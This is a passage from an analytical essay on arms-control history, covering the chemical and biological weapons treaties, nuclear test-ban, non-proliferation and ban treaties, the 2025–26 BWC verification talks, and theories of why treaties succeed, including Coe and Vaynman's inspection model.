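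Opponents argued that Iraq, Libya and North Korea would not join the treaty, that inspectors would miss small stocks, and that foreign officials would search American businesses without a warrant and steal their secrets. They also feared that the articles on trade and on protection against chemical weapons would oblige the United States to share technology with Iran. Supporters answered that the United States had already decided to destroy its own stockpile, so rejecting the treaty would mean giving up inspections abroad without keeping any chemical weapons.

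On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, so the treaty would enter into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If the Senate had not acted by then, the United States would have had no say in setting up the OPCW, and its companies would have faced restrictions on trade in listed chemicals. The main association of American chemical manufacturers lobbied for approval, which made it harder to argue that the treaty would ruin the industry. Dole changed his mind, and on 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

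The senators attached 28 conditions, one of which bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Congress was also slow to pass the law needed to collect data from companies. Two years after the treaty entered into force, the OPCW had not inspected any American civilian industry, and manufacturers elsewhere were growing reluctant to accept inspections that their American competitors avoided.

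### The BWC protocol and its collapse in 2001

According to Mathews's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, several governments regretted the BWC's lack of verification as soon as negotiators finished the treaty in September 1971. From 1995 the parties tried to add verification through a legally binding protocol that borrowed heavily from the CWC, with declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, investigations on request and a permanent organisation. Perry Robinson's briefing for them, *The CWC Verification Regime* (1998), covered what the chemical system would mean for drug and biotechnology companies.

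The negotiators used a rolling text here too. The draft had more than 3,000 square brackets at its peak in late 1998 and fewer than 1,500 by April 2000, according to *Oegstgeest meeting of the CBW Study Group* (2000), a report from Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament movement. The chairman, Tóth, had handled the council seats for von Wagner. In March 2001, like von Wagner before him, he issued a clean text with his own compromises.

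On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. The government of George W. Bush, whose father had pushed the CWC through, also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. It refused to negotiate further amendments, and in December it proposed ending the group's mandate. Agreement was also difficult because Iran, China and others wanted fewer export controls, and Russia wanted lists and thresholds that many Western governments opposed. Most delegations were still ready to continue from Tóth's text, but the American refusal ended the talks.

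Part of the American case was sound. An inspector can count tonnes of thiodiglycol, but a technician can grow a large batch of bacteria from a small vial, so records that balance at a vaccine plant prove very little. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would still make a secret programme riskier and harder to run. The protocol differed from the CWC more in its politics. American drug companies worried that visitors would take valuable strains and processes, and their association opposed routine visits. Nobody had won them over beforehand, as Evans and the trial inspections had done with the chemical companies. Unlike the CWC's negotiators, Tóth also had no American president who wanted a treaty.

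### The verification talks of 2025 and 2026

The BWC's parties put verification back on their agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) noted that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition.

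The talks have moved much more slowly. In December 2025 the working group closed its seventh session without a final report, having only just reached page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025). An extra session in February 2026 made modest progress. When delegates met again in August, the United States questioned whether the text should describe future verification arrangements as "legally-binding", and India wanted them to apply equally to every party. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the great majority of delegations broadly supported the draft in recent sessions and names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected.

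By the end of that session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but every agreement is provisional until they accept the whole report. The unresolved parts include sanctions and trade restrictions, which have divided them for decades. The draft would set up bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, and a further working group to discuss what verification might involve, but it would not create inspections.

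The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the results go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie doubts that governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some delegates have privately raised the idea of moving part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

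## Nuclear weapons and what advocates achieved against great-power interests

The governments that banned germ weapons, nerve gas and landmines had mostly decided they could do without these weapons, but no nuclear power has decided that about its whole arsenal. Scientists, campaigners and diplomats from smaller countries have been pressing the nuclear powers since 1945 and have won several treaties, though few gave them everything they asked for.

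### Szilard and the Baruch Plan

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped to start the American bomb project. In March 1945, before the first bomb test, he wrote a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt. The chemist Linus Pauling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace* (1963), that the memorandum argued that international control of the weapons might give civilisation a chance to survive. Roosevelt died before reading it. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be Harry Truman's secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

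A year later the American government proposed something close to what Szilard wanted. Its advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, suggested an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. They doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation.

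Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed that governments ban the weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls separately.

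Each offer required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet project continued. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

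Szilard had more success at home. He and other scientists lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and Congress passed a law doing so in 1946. The law also severely restricted the sharing of nuclear information with other countries.

### Pauling, milk teeth and fallout

After 1946, campaigners found it easier to attack nuclear testing than the weapons themselves. In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb, about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, at Bikini in the Pacific. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died.

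In May 1957 Pauling wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. He argued in it that every test added to the radiation that damages human genes, and that continued testing would spread the bomb to more governments. He described a test ban as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the National Library of Medicine, President Dwight Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". The library puts the number of signatures at 9,235 when Pauling took the petition to the United Nations in January 1958. Pauling's own figure of 11,021, from 49 countries, probably includes later signers.

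In 1963 he estimated that fission products from the tests would cause about 100,000 children to be born with gross defects, and that radioactive carbon would cause another 1.5 million over thousands of years. He acknowledged that the true numbers could be a fifth as large or five times as large, or even further off.

The evidence from children's teeth was much firmer. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and ends up in growing bones and teeth. Milk teeth form around the time of birth and fall out years later, so scientists could use them to measure what a child had absorbed early in life. In 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis, working with scientists at the city's universities, began asking parents to send in their children's teeth. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published the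 first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 levels had risen severalfold among children born in the early 1950s, as the tests grew larger.

Teeth can show exposure but not illness, so the survey did not prove Pauling's casualty figures. But its results made it hard to describe fallout as a problem only for remote islands. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records, cites a government study completed in 2001 that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

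Public alarm had begun to affect policy before the tooth survey started. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the "slight military gains" from more testing would be "outweighed by the political losses", as PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* recounts. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. But the public did not always side with the campaigners. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans approved of testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, and the United States followed within weeks.

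The fallout argument also had a limit that Pauling did not acknowledge in his appeal. A bomb exploded deep underground releases little fallout, so a government could fully answer the medical objection by moving its tests there.

### Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

Norman Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, an American magazine, and in 1957 helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. He became an intermediary because Pope John XXIII asked him to see Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, about relations with the Vatican. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Cousins visited President John F. Kennedy in November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that his administration wanted peaceful relations and that a test ban was a way towards them.

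Cousins talked with Khrushchev alone for more than three hours that December. Within days Khrushchev, who had been refusing inspections on Soviet soil, wrote to Kennedy accepting them in principle. He offered two or three a year, believing an American negotiator had said this would be enough. The negotiator denied saying so, the Americans asked for eight to ten, and Khrushchev felt they had tricked him.

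Kennedy sent Cousins back, and in April 1963, after six hours at Khrushchev's country retreat, Cousins got Khrushchev to accept that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding". But Khrushchev would not increase his offer and said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering the Russians an end to the Cold War, and supplied a draft. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, drew on it for the 10 June address at American University, in which Kennedy announced a halt to American atmospheric tests and new talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he proposed a treaty that would leave out underground tests, and negotiators agreed on the text by 25 July.

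Historians disagree about how much credit Cousins deserves for this. Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, credits him with making the thaw possible. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, judges that he played "only a small part" in the larger effort but stepped in at a pivotal moment. Pietrobon's view fits the records better. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were also writing to Khrushchev that spring, and the Moscow talks came from their letters. Cousins had also gone to Russia to rescue a full ban with inspections, but nobody managed to. He deserves more credit for the speech, since Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote that the State Department would never have proposed one like it.

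After the signing, Cousins ran the citizens' committee that campaigned for the treaty, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Governments could detect most such tests from outside the country conducting them, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris. Underground explosions mainly produce tremors, which seismologists in the early 1960s could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The American government concluded that verifying a ban on underground tests would require on-site inspections.

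In the early 1960s the United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year, meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred tremors. That estimate rested partly on the work of Air Force analysts who had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. Better data helped the Americans reduce their demand to between eight and ten, and Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. The two sides were then only two or three inspections a year apart, though they had never agreed on what an inspection team could do on arrival.

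Khrushchev believed inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way of getting qualified observers into the Soviet Union.

A treaty that left out underground tests avoided the quarrel and suited both governments in other ways. In July 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had advised Kennedy that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Khrushchev could use the treaty to isolate China, which was about to build a bomb against Soviet wishes. At a reception in Moscow, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help hold China to account when it tested a bomb.

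Kennedy also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. He agreed to their demands for an aggressive programme of underground tests, continued support for the weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries.

Pauling later asked why governments had not accepted the same terms in 1959 or 1961, since the tests of 1961 and 1962 released three-quarters of the explosive force of all the tests. He blamed all three governments, which is too even-handed. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan offered one in September 1961. The Soviet Union refused both times and insisted on a full ban, which was also what the campaigners wanted.

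The treaty stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the air, although France and China refused to sign and continued theirs. It did not slow the development of weapons, and Kimball and Boese argue in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the treaty reduced public pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Governments did not complete a treaty against all tests until 1996. The U.S. Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

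### Aiken's resolutions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, sought much less from the nuclear powers. In October 1958 he proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments prevent any more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and many of its allies were reluctant, because they were discussing how to share nuclear weapons within NATO. Aiken withdrew the draft after a trial vote in which more states abstained than supported its main point.

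He came back every year with new wording. The Assembly adopted a version in 1959, when the Soviet Union abstained, and another in 1960, when the United States did. In December 1961 it adopted a third without opposition. This one called for a treaty under which states with nuclear weapons would not give up control of them to others or pass on the information needed to make them, and states without them would not make or acquire them.

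The word "control" made the formula acceptable to Washington because American bombs could stay in West Germany or Italy as long as Americans kept custody of them. Records from the following year show that the superpowers' interests already overlapped. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador in August 1962 that both countries would be better off if no other state developed nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and the Soviet government most feared a West German bomb.

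A dispute over a proposed NATO nuclear fleet delayed agreement for several more years. After the United States dropped the plan, the superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closely follow Aiken's two promises. When the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, Aiken was the first to sign in Moscow, in acknowledgement that he had proposed the idea.

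States without the bomb wanted more in return for agreeing not to acquire it. Mexico and other non-aligned countries got the superpowers to add an article committing all parties to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith". The article set no deadline and specified no weapons to be destroyed. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

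Unlike Pauling and Cousins, Aiken got nearly everything he had asked for. But the rule he proposed mainly bound countries other than the superpowers, and the superpowers increasingly wanted it themselves. Aiken contributed wording that both could accept and kept the proposal before the Assembly while they were still arguing about NATO.

### García Robles and the Latin American zone

The Cuban missile crisis showed governments in Latin America that another country's nuclear weapons could make their region a target. In April 1963 the presidents of Mexico, Brazil, Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador called for an agreement to keep such weapons out. Alfonso García Robles, a senior Mexican diplomat, chaired the negotiations that produced the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Governments signed it in February 1967 in the Mexico City district that gave the treaty its name.

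The hardest dispute was over when the treaty would take effect. Brazil wanted to wait until every country in the region had joined and all the nuclear powers had promised to respect it. This would have given Cuba, or any nuclear power, a veto. Mexico wanted the treaty to take effect quickly. The negotiators wrote Brazil's conditions into the text but allowed any state to waive them and be bound at once. García Robles usually gets the credit for this solution. Most countries used the waiver, so the zone was operating among them long before it was complete.

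The treaty's weakness was that the countries most likely to build a bomb could stay out. Brazil ratified without the waiver and Argentina did not ratify, and both pursued nuclear programmes that worried their neighbours. They joined fully only in 1994, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and the two countries had agreed to inspect each other.

In a separate protocol, the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. All five had ratified it by 1979. They gave up little, because none kept nuclear weapons in an independent Latin American country or seriously planned to. The treaty also lets each member decide whether ships carrying nuclear weapons may pass through, which protected the US Navy's practice of neither confirming nor denying whether its ships carried them. García Robles shared the 1982 Nobel Peace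 Prize with Alva Myrdal of Sweden.

### Kmentt, Fihn and the treaty of 2017

By 2010 many governments thought the nuclear powers had ignored their promise to negotiate on disarmament. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, who later worked on autonomous weapons, was one of the officials who looked for a way to make progress without them. Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Doctors and relief workers gave evidence that no country could cope with the casualties from even one bomb on a city. Kmentt organised the last conference, in Vienna, where 158 states took part. When it ended, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments later endorsed the pledge.

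Beatrice Fihn, a Swedish lawyer, became head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2014. ICAN borrowed its method from the landmine campaign. Fihn and her colleagues argued that a treaty could ban nuclear weapons before the nuclear-armed states agreed to it, as had happened with other weapons, and that those states' objections were a reason to negotiate without them. Older disarmament groups had generally assumed that abolishing nuclear weapons by treaty would require those states' agreement.

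In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations, on a proposal from six countries that included Ireland and Mexico, the home countries of Aiken and García Robles. This again changed the forum, from the Conference on Disarmament to a body that decides by majority. The nuclear powers and almost all of their allies stayed away from the negotiations. On 7 July 2017 delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The United States, Britain and France said they would never join. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

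Parties to the treaty may never develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow others to station them on their territory. A nuclear power could join after destroying its arsenal or with a binding plan to destroy it, but the treaty leaves most of the verification for later negotiation. Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

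The nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026 (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states (the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) were absent. America's allies in NATO and Asia stayed away too (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). The conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Delegates agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but did not settle how to fund it in the longer term (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

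### Can a ban work on states that reject it?

Supporters of the treaty do not expect Russia or the United States to sign soon. They expect stigma to work slowly, as more governments treat nuclear weapons as illegitimate and the owners find them harder to defend, finance and station abroad. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) argues that this pressure grows with each new member and each government that merely stops opposing the treaty. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, may be an example. In 2022 it switched from voting against the treaty at the General Assembly to abstaining, and the Monitor now lists it as undecided. That November the G20 leaders' declaration, which Russia, China and the United States all accepted, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's parties had condemned nuclear threats five months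 earlier, though the taboo on using the weapons is decades older than the treaty.

The Monitor also finds that the ban treaty's ratifications have largely followed the same path as those of the BWC and the NPT at the same age, though it has had fewer than either. The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because both older treaties had the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as parties within ten years of opening for signature. The ban treaty's growth has also slowed. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* counted 74 parties in late September 2025, so the treaty gained one in the following fourteen months.

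Sceptics argue that a ban changes little without the nuclear-armed states, because its members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. The best test of the two readings is the 33 countries that own no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for protection. Many are democracies with active campaigns, and they could join without dismantling any warheads, but none has. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

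There is less evidence for opponents' further claim that the treaty harms the NPT by dividing its members. The last three NPT review conferences ended without agreement, but the first failure, in 2015, came before the ban negotiations and mainly concerned the Middle East. In 2022, Russia blocked agreement over language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

So far the evidence favours the sceptics on arsenals and alliances. A slower effect is still possible, since nine years is a short time for governments to change what they consider legitimate. But supporters have not said how long they would wait or what would count as failure, which makes the claim very hard to test. The pressure is also likely to be uneven, because campaigners can lobby parliaments and banks in Britain or France much more easily than in Russia, China or North Korea.

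### Partial limits and abolition

The nuclear powers accepted limits that left their arsenals intact and rejected every proposal that did not:

| Advocate | Request | Result | What the nuclear powers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | International control of nuclear weapons | No treaty | American bombs and the Soviet bomb project |
| Pauling and Cousins | An end to all tests, as a step towards disarmament | A ban on tests in the air, under water and in space | Underground testing |
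| Aiken | A ban on the spread of nuclear weapons | The NPT | Their arsenals, with a promise to negotiate |
| García Robles | A region free of nuclear weapons | The Treaty of Tlatelolco | Their arsenals elsewhere, and passage for their ships |
| Kmentt and Fihn | A complete ban | A complete ban that binds only its members | Everything |

It would be circular to call a limit convenient for the powers because they accepted it. For the test ban and the NPT, records from before the agreements avoid this problem. McNamara's advice on underground testing came a year before the 1963 treaty, and Rusk's remark to the Soviet ambassador came six years before the NPT.

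These interests could change somewhat, however. Eisenhower's officials saw military value in atmospheric testing, and they began to doubt that it was worthwhile only when fear of fallout made it harmful to the country's reputation. Pauling and SANE helped to make atmospheric testing too unpopular to continue, but nobody has yet done the same for the possession of nuclear weapons by a government that believes its survival depends on them.

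## Whether the individuals made the difference, and why the treaties came when they did

To say that a person caused a treaty is to say what would have happened without that person. Nobody can run 1970 again without Meselson, but the claim breaks into four premises, and the records bear on each of them:

1. The outcome was still open.
2. The person acted while it was open, and the action reached whoever was deciding.
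3. Nobody else would have done the same in time.
4. The treaty, or some part of it, depended on the action.

All four have to be true. Popular accounts usually show that the person acted at the right moment and assume the rest. The claim looks most promising at three moments: Nixon's toxin decision of February 1970, Axworthy's invitation of October 1996, and the draft chemical weapons treaty that Evans presented in March 1992.

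### The toxin decision

The outcome was open until very late. In his *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, DuBridge commented on a decision paper dated 4 February, ten days before the White House announcement. He still favoured letting the Pentagon develop toxins once chemists could synthesise them, and thought this would satisfy most of Nixon's critics because the military would no longer need biological production plants at Pine Bluff. Meselson's paper had gone to Kissinger in January, and he told Statecraft that an assistant had marked up Kissinger's copy, so it did reach the people deciding.

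It is much harder to show that nobody else would have made the case. In a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Gerard Smith urged Kissinger to renounce toxins however they were made. Smith wrote that keeping them would damage the credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British draft, and perhaps interest other countries in toxins. Credibility and proliferation were also Meselson's main arguments, and Smith could make them from an official post. But Smith may have got them from Meselson, who had advised the same agency in 1963. Meselson also told Kissinger in his covering letter that he was sending the paper to several other people concerned with the problem. When an adviser's arguments spread widely, it is harder to tell from the files whether others would have made them without him.

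The BWC's coverage of toxins probably depended on the toxin decision, because the United States could hardly have signed a ban on toxins of every origin while keeping synthetic ones for itself. The treaty itself did not depend on that decision, since Britain had already drafted it and Nixon had endorsed its aims.

### Axworthy's invitation

The case that Axworthy made the difference is stronger. The CCW review had just failed to produce a ban, so the outcome was open. The governments that wanted a ban were horrified when he set a deadline, which is the best evidence that nobody else was about to set one.

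That evidence is about the deadline, though, not the idea of leaving the CCW. Belgium had already banned mines at home, Austria was willing to draft a treaty, and Norway was willing to host the final conference. One of them would probably have sponsored a treaty eventually. Norway did so for cluster munitions ten years later, although by then it had Axworthy's example to follow.

A later mine ban might have been weaker. *Changing History?* (2017), a chapter on arms control since the Cold War, argues that the confusion after the Soviet collapse gave small states and campaigners unusual freedom to act. They had less of it after the attacks of September 2001, when large states became more reluctant to limit their weapons. The cluster munitions treaty was negotiated in these harder conditions, and it is narrower and has fewer members. If the argument is right, a mine ban delayed by five or six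 years could well have contained the exceptions that delegates at the Oslo conference refused.

### The Australian text

The case that an individual made the difference is weakest for Evans's draft. By March 1992 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections, Bush had given up the American reserve, and the conference had told von Wagner to finish that year. With those instructions, von Wagner would have had to write a clean text sooner or later. He issued one three months after Evans's draft, and most of its contents were already settled or close to it. The Australians probably saved the negotiators some months.

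A few months can still affect a treaty's chances. Tóth issued his clean text of the BWC protocol in March 2001, two months after George W. Bush became president, and Bush's officials rejected it. Clinton's officials might have rejected it too, but they never had to decide. The chemical negotiators finished in September 1992, two months before the elder Bush, who had promoted the treaty since 1983, lost re-election. Bennett finds that most arms control treaties take decades, and that proposals often wait for a political opening that may not last. A team with a text ready can use the opening, even if somebody else would have written a similar text a year later.

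### Military value, great-power interest and shocks

A simpler explanation for all these treaties is that governments give up weapons they do not need. This explains much, including why governments have treated germ weapons and mines differently from nuclear weapons, and it helps explain why opponents of the mine ban resisted so little. *Changing History?* suggests that the large states were not much inclined to block the treaty partly because mines had low strategic value. Toxins fit as well. Meselson told Statecraft how Nixon had decided and added, in cruder words, that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

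The weapons' low military value does not explain when the treaties came. In 1973, after nineteen governments requested it, the ICRC consulted specialists on weapons that cause unnecessary or indiscriminate suffering. They concluded that some uses of anti-personnel mines did far more harm than armies needed to put soldiers out of action, and called for talks on restrictions or even a prohibition. At meetings in 1974 and 1976, governments disagreed about whether mines were indiscriminate by nature or whether self-destruct devices would solve the problem. Sweden wanted prohibitions but could not find enough support against the superpowers. The 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions did not restrict any weapons. Mines may have been somewhat more useful in the 1970s, when armies faced each other across Germany, than in 1997, but African and Latin American governments needed them no more in the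 1970s than they did later.

A weapon's military value is also partly a matter of opinion, and advocates worked to change that opinion. The retired generals recruited by the landmine campaign made it respectable for a defence minister to say that armies could do without mines.

Another explanation is that treaties come when the great powers gain from them. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three things governments want from negotiations: disarmament, stability, and an advantage over the other side. He finds that they often pursue several at once, as Nixon did in the 1972 treaty limiting defences against missiles. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This argument fits the NPT very well, and the test ban fairly well, given Khrushchev's quarrel with China.

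But a country does not automatically act on its interests. The United States had reason to keep cheap strategic weapons out of the world throughout the 1950s and 1960s, yet it went on developing them at Fort Detrick. Meselson told officials what their interest was, so in his case the interest and the individual are parts of the same explanation. Major-power interest does not explain the Mine Ban Treaty, which three of the five nuclear powers refused to join. Rutherford treats it as an exception to the rule that major powers start most major arms control treaties, usually without campaigners.

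Trachtenberg (2025) takes the argument from interest further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that meaningful arms control between the United States and its rivals is impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to upset the existing order. Soviet cheating on the BWC is good evidence for this view, but the 1987 treaty under which the superpowers destroyed their medium-range land-based missiles is good evidence against it.

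The case for shocks is that ministers rarely attend to weapons until something forces them to. Bennett concludes that an arms control initiative needs a sense of urgency, either from a horrific use of the weapon or from a threat of disaster. Public pressure would probably have led to some kind of American review in 1969 even without Meselson. A chronology by CBW Events records that on 7 April the *New York Times* ran an editorial complaining of the government's "deep silence" about chemical and biological weapons, and Laird asked for the review three weeks later.

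Shocks are much more common than treaties, though. Iraq used gas for five years before the ceasefire of 1988, and governments took another four to agree on the text of a treaty banning chemical weapons. No sudden event preceded the landmine campaign, which drew on evidence that hospitals had gathered over many years. A shock also doesn't determine how governments will respond. Nixon gave up biological weapons, even though the accidents of 1968 and 1969 had involved nerve gas.

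### Inspection without exposing secrets

The last rival explanation is that governments reach agreement when they can check on each other safely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes the best case for it. Arming is expensive, and two rivals who arm against each other often end up roughly where a bargain would have put them, but with less money. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals fail to make that bargain because inspectors would see other things besides whether a government is complying. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat, but they point out that a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

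In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. Under a deal, A makes concessions and B does not arm. Simplifying their symbols slightly, B will keep the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. In any period a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. G is what B gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is what both sides together save by not arming or fighting, which is the most A can offer B and later withdraw. B loses S if A learns of the cheating. A learns of it if the effort succeeds, since B will then reveal the weapon, or if the effort fails and A detects it anyway, which has probability τ.

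In an invented example where δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.2, S is 2 and G is 10, A needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If G is 13 instead, because the weapon would matter more in a war, the minimum rises to about 49 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites already meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up, and may reveal its weaknesses. The security requirement is the maximum openness B can allow before A would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned, than to keep the deal. In the first example, if any inspections giving more than a 25 per cent chance of detection would also show A how to win a war, no inspection scheme can work, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

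In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could accept enough inspection to make detection of any cheating certain, without losing anything. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

Their evidence comes from three periods:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and captured recordings show him and his officials discussing the danger. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons.
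- **The great powers between the world wars.** They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, because conscripts and civil aircraft could quickly become military ones and only inspectors could have checked. Britain refused inspectors, fearing they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and lead France to doubt British promises of protection.
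- **The Cold War.** A proposed freeze on nuclear delivery systems failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles from above. In the talks on medium-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled for inspecting one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

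The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is especially useful because the rivals and the type of weapon stayed the same while monitoring improved. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and other things changed too, including the size of the Soviet arsenal. They point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it does not mean the dilemma caused all that spending. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

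Coe and Vaynman's main cases do not include the treaties that made Meselson, Axworthy and Evans well known, but their theory fits some of these treaties closely. The 1963 test ban covered the explosions that governments could detect from abroad and left out those that needed inspectors to verify. The chemical weapons talks moved forward once managed access allowed a government to hide its stealth aircraft while showing that it had no nerve gas. The OPCW's work also matches one of their suggestions, a third party that reports on compliance and keeps everything else confidential.

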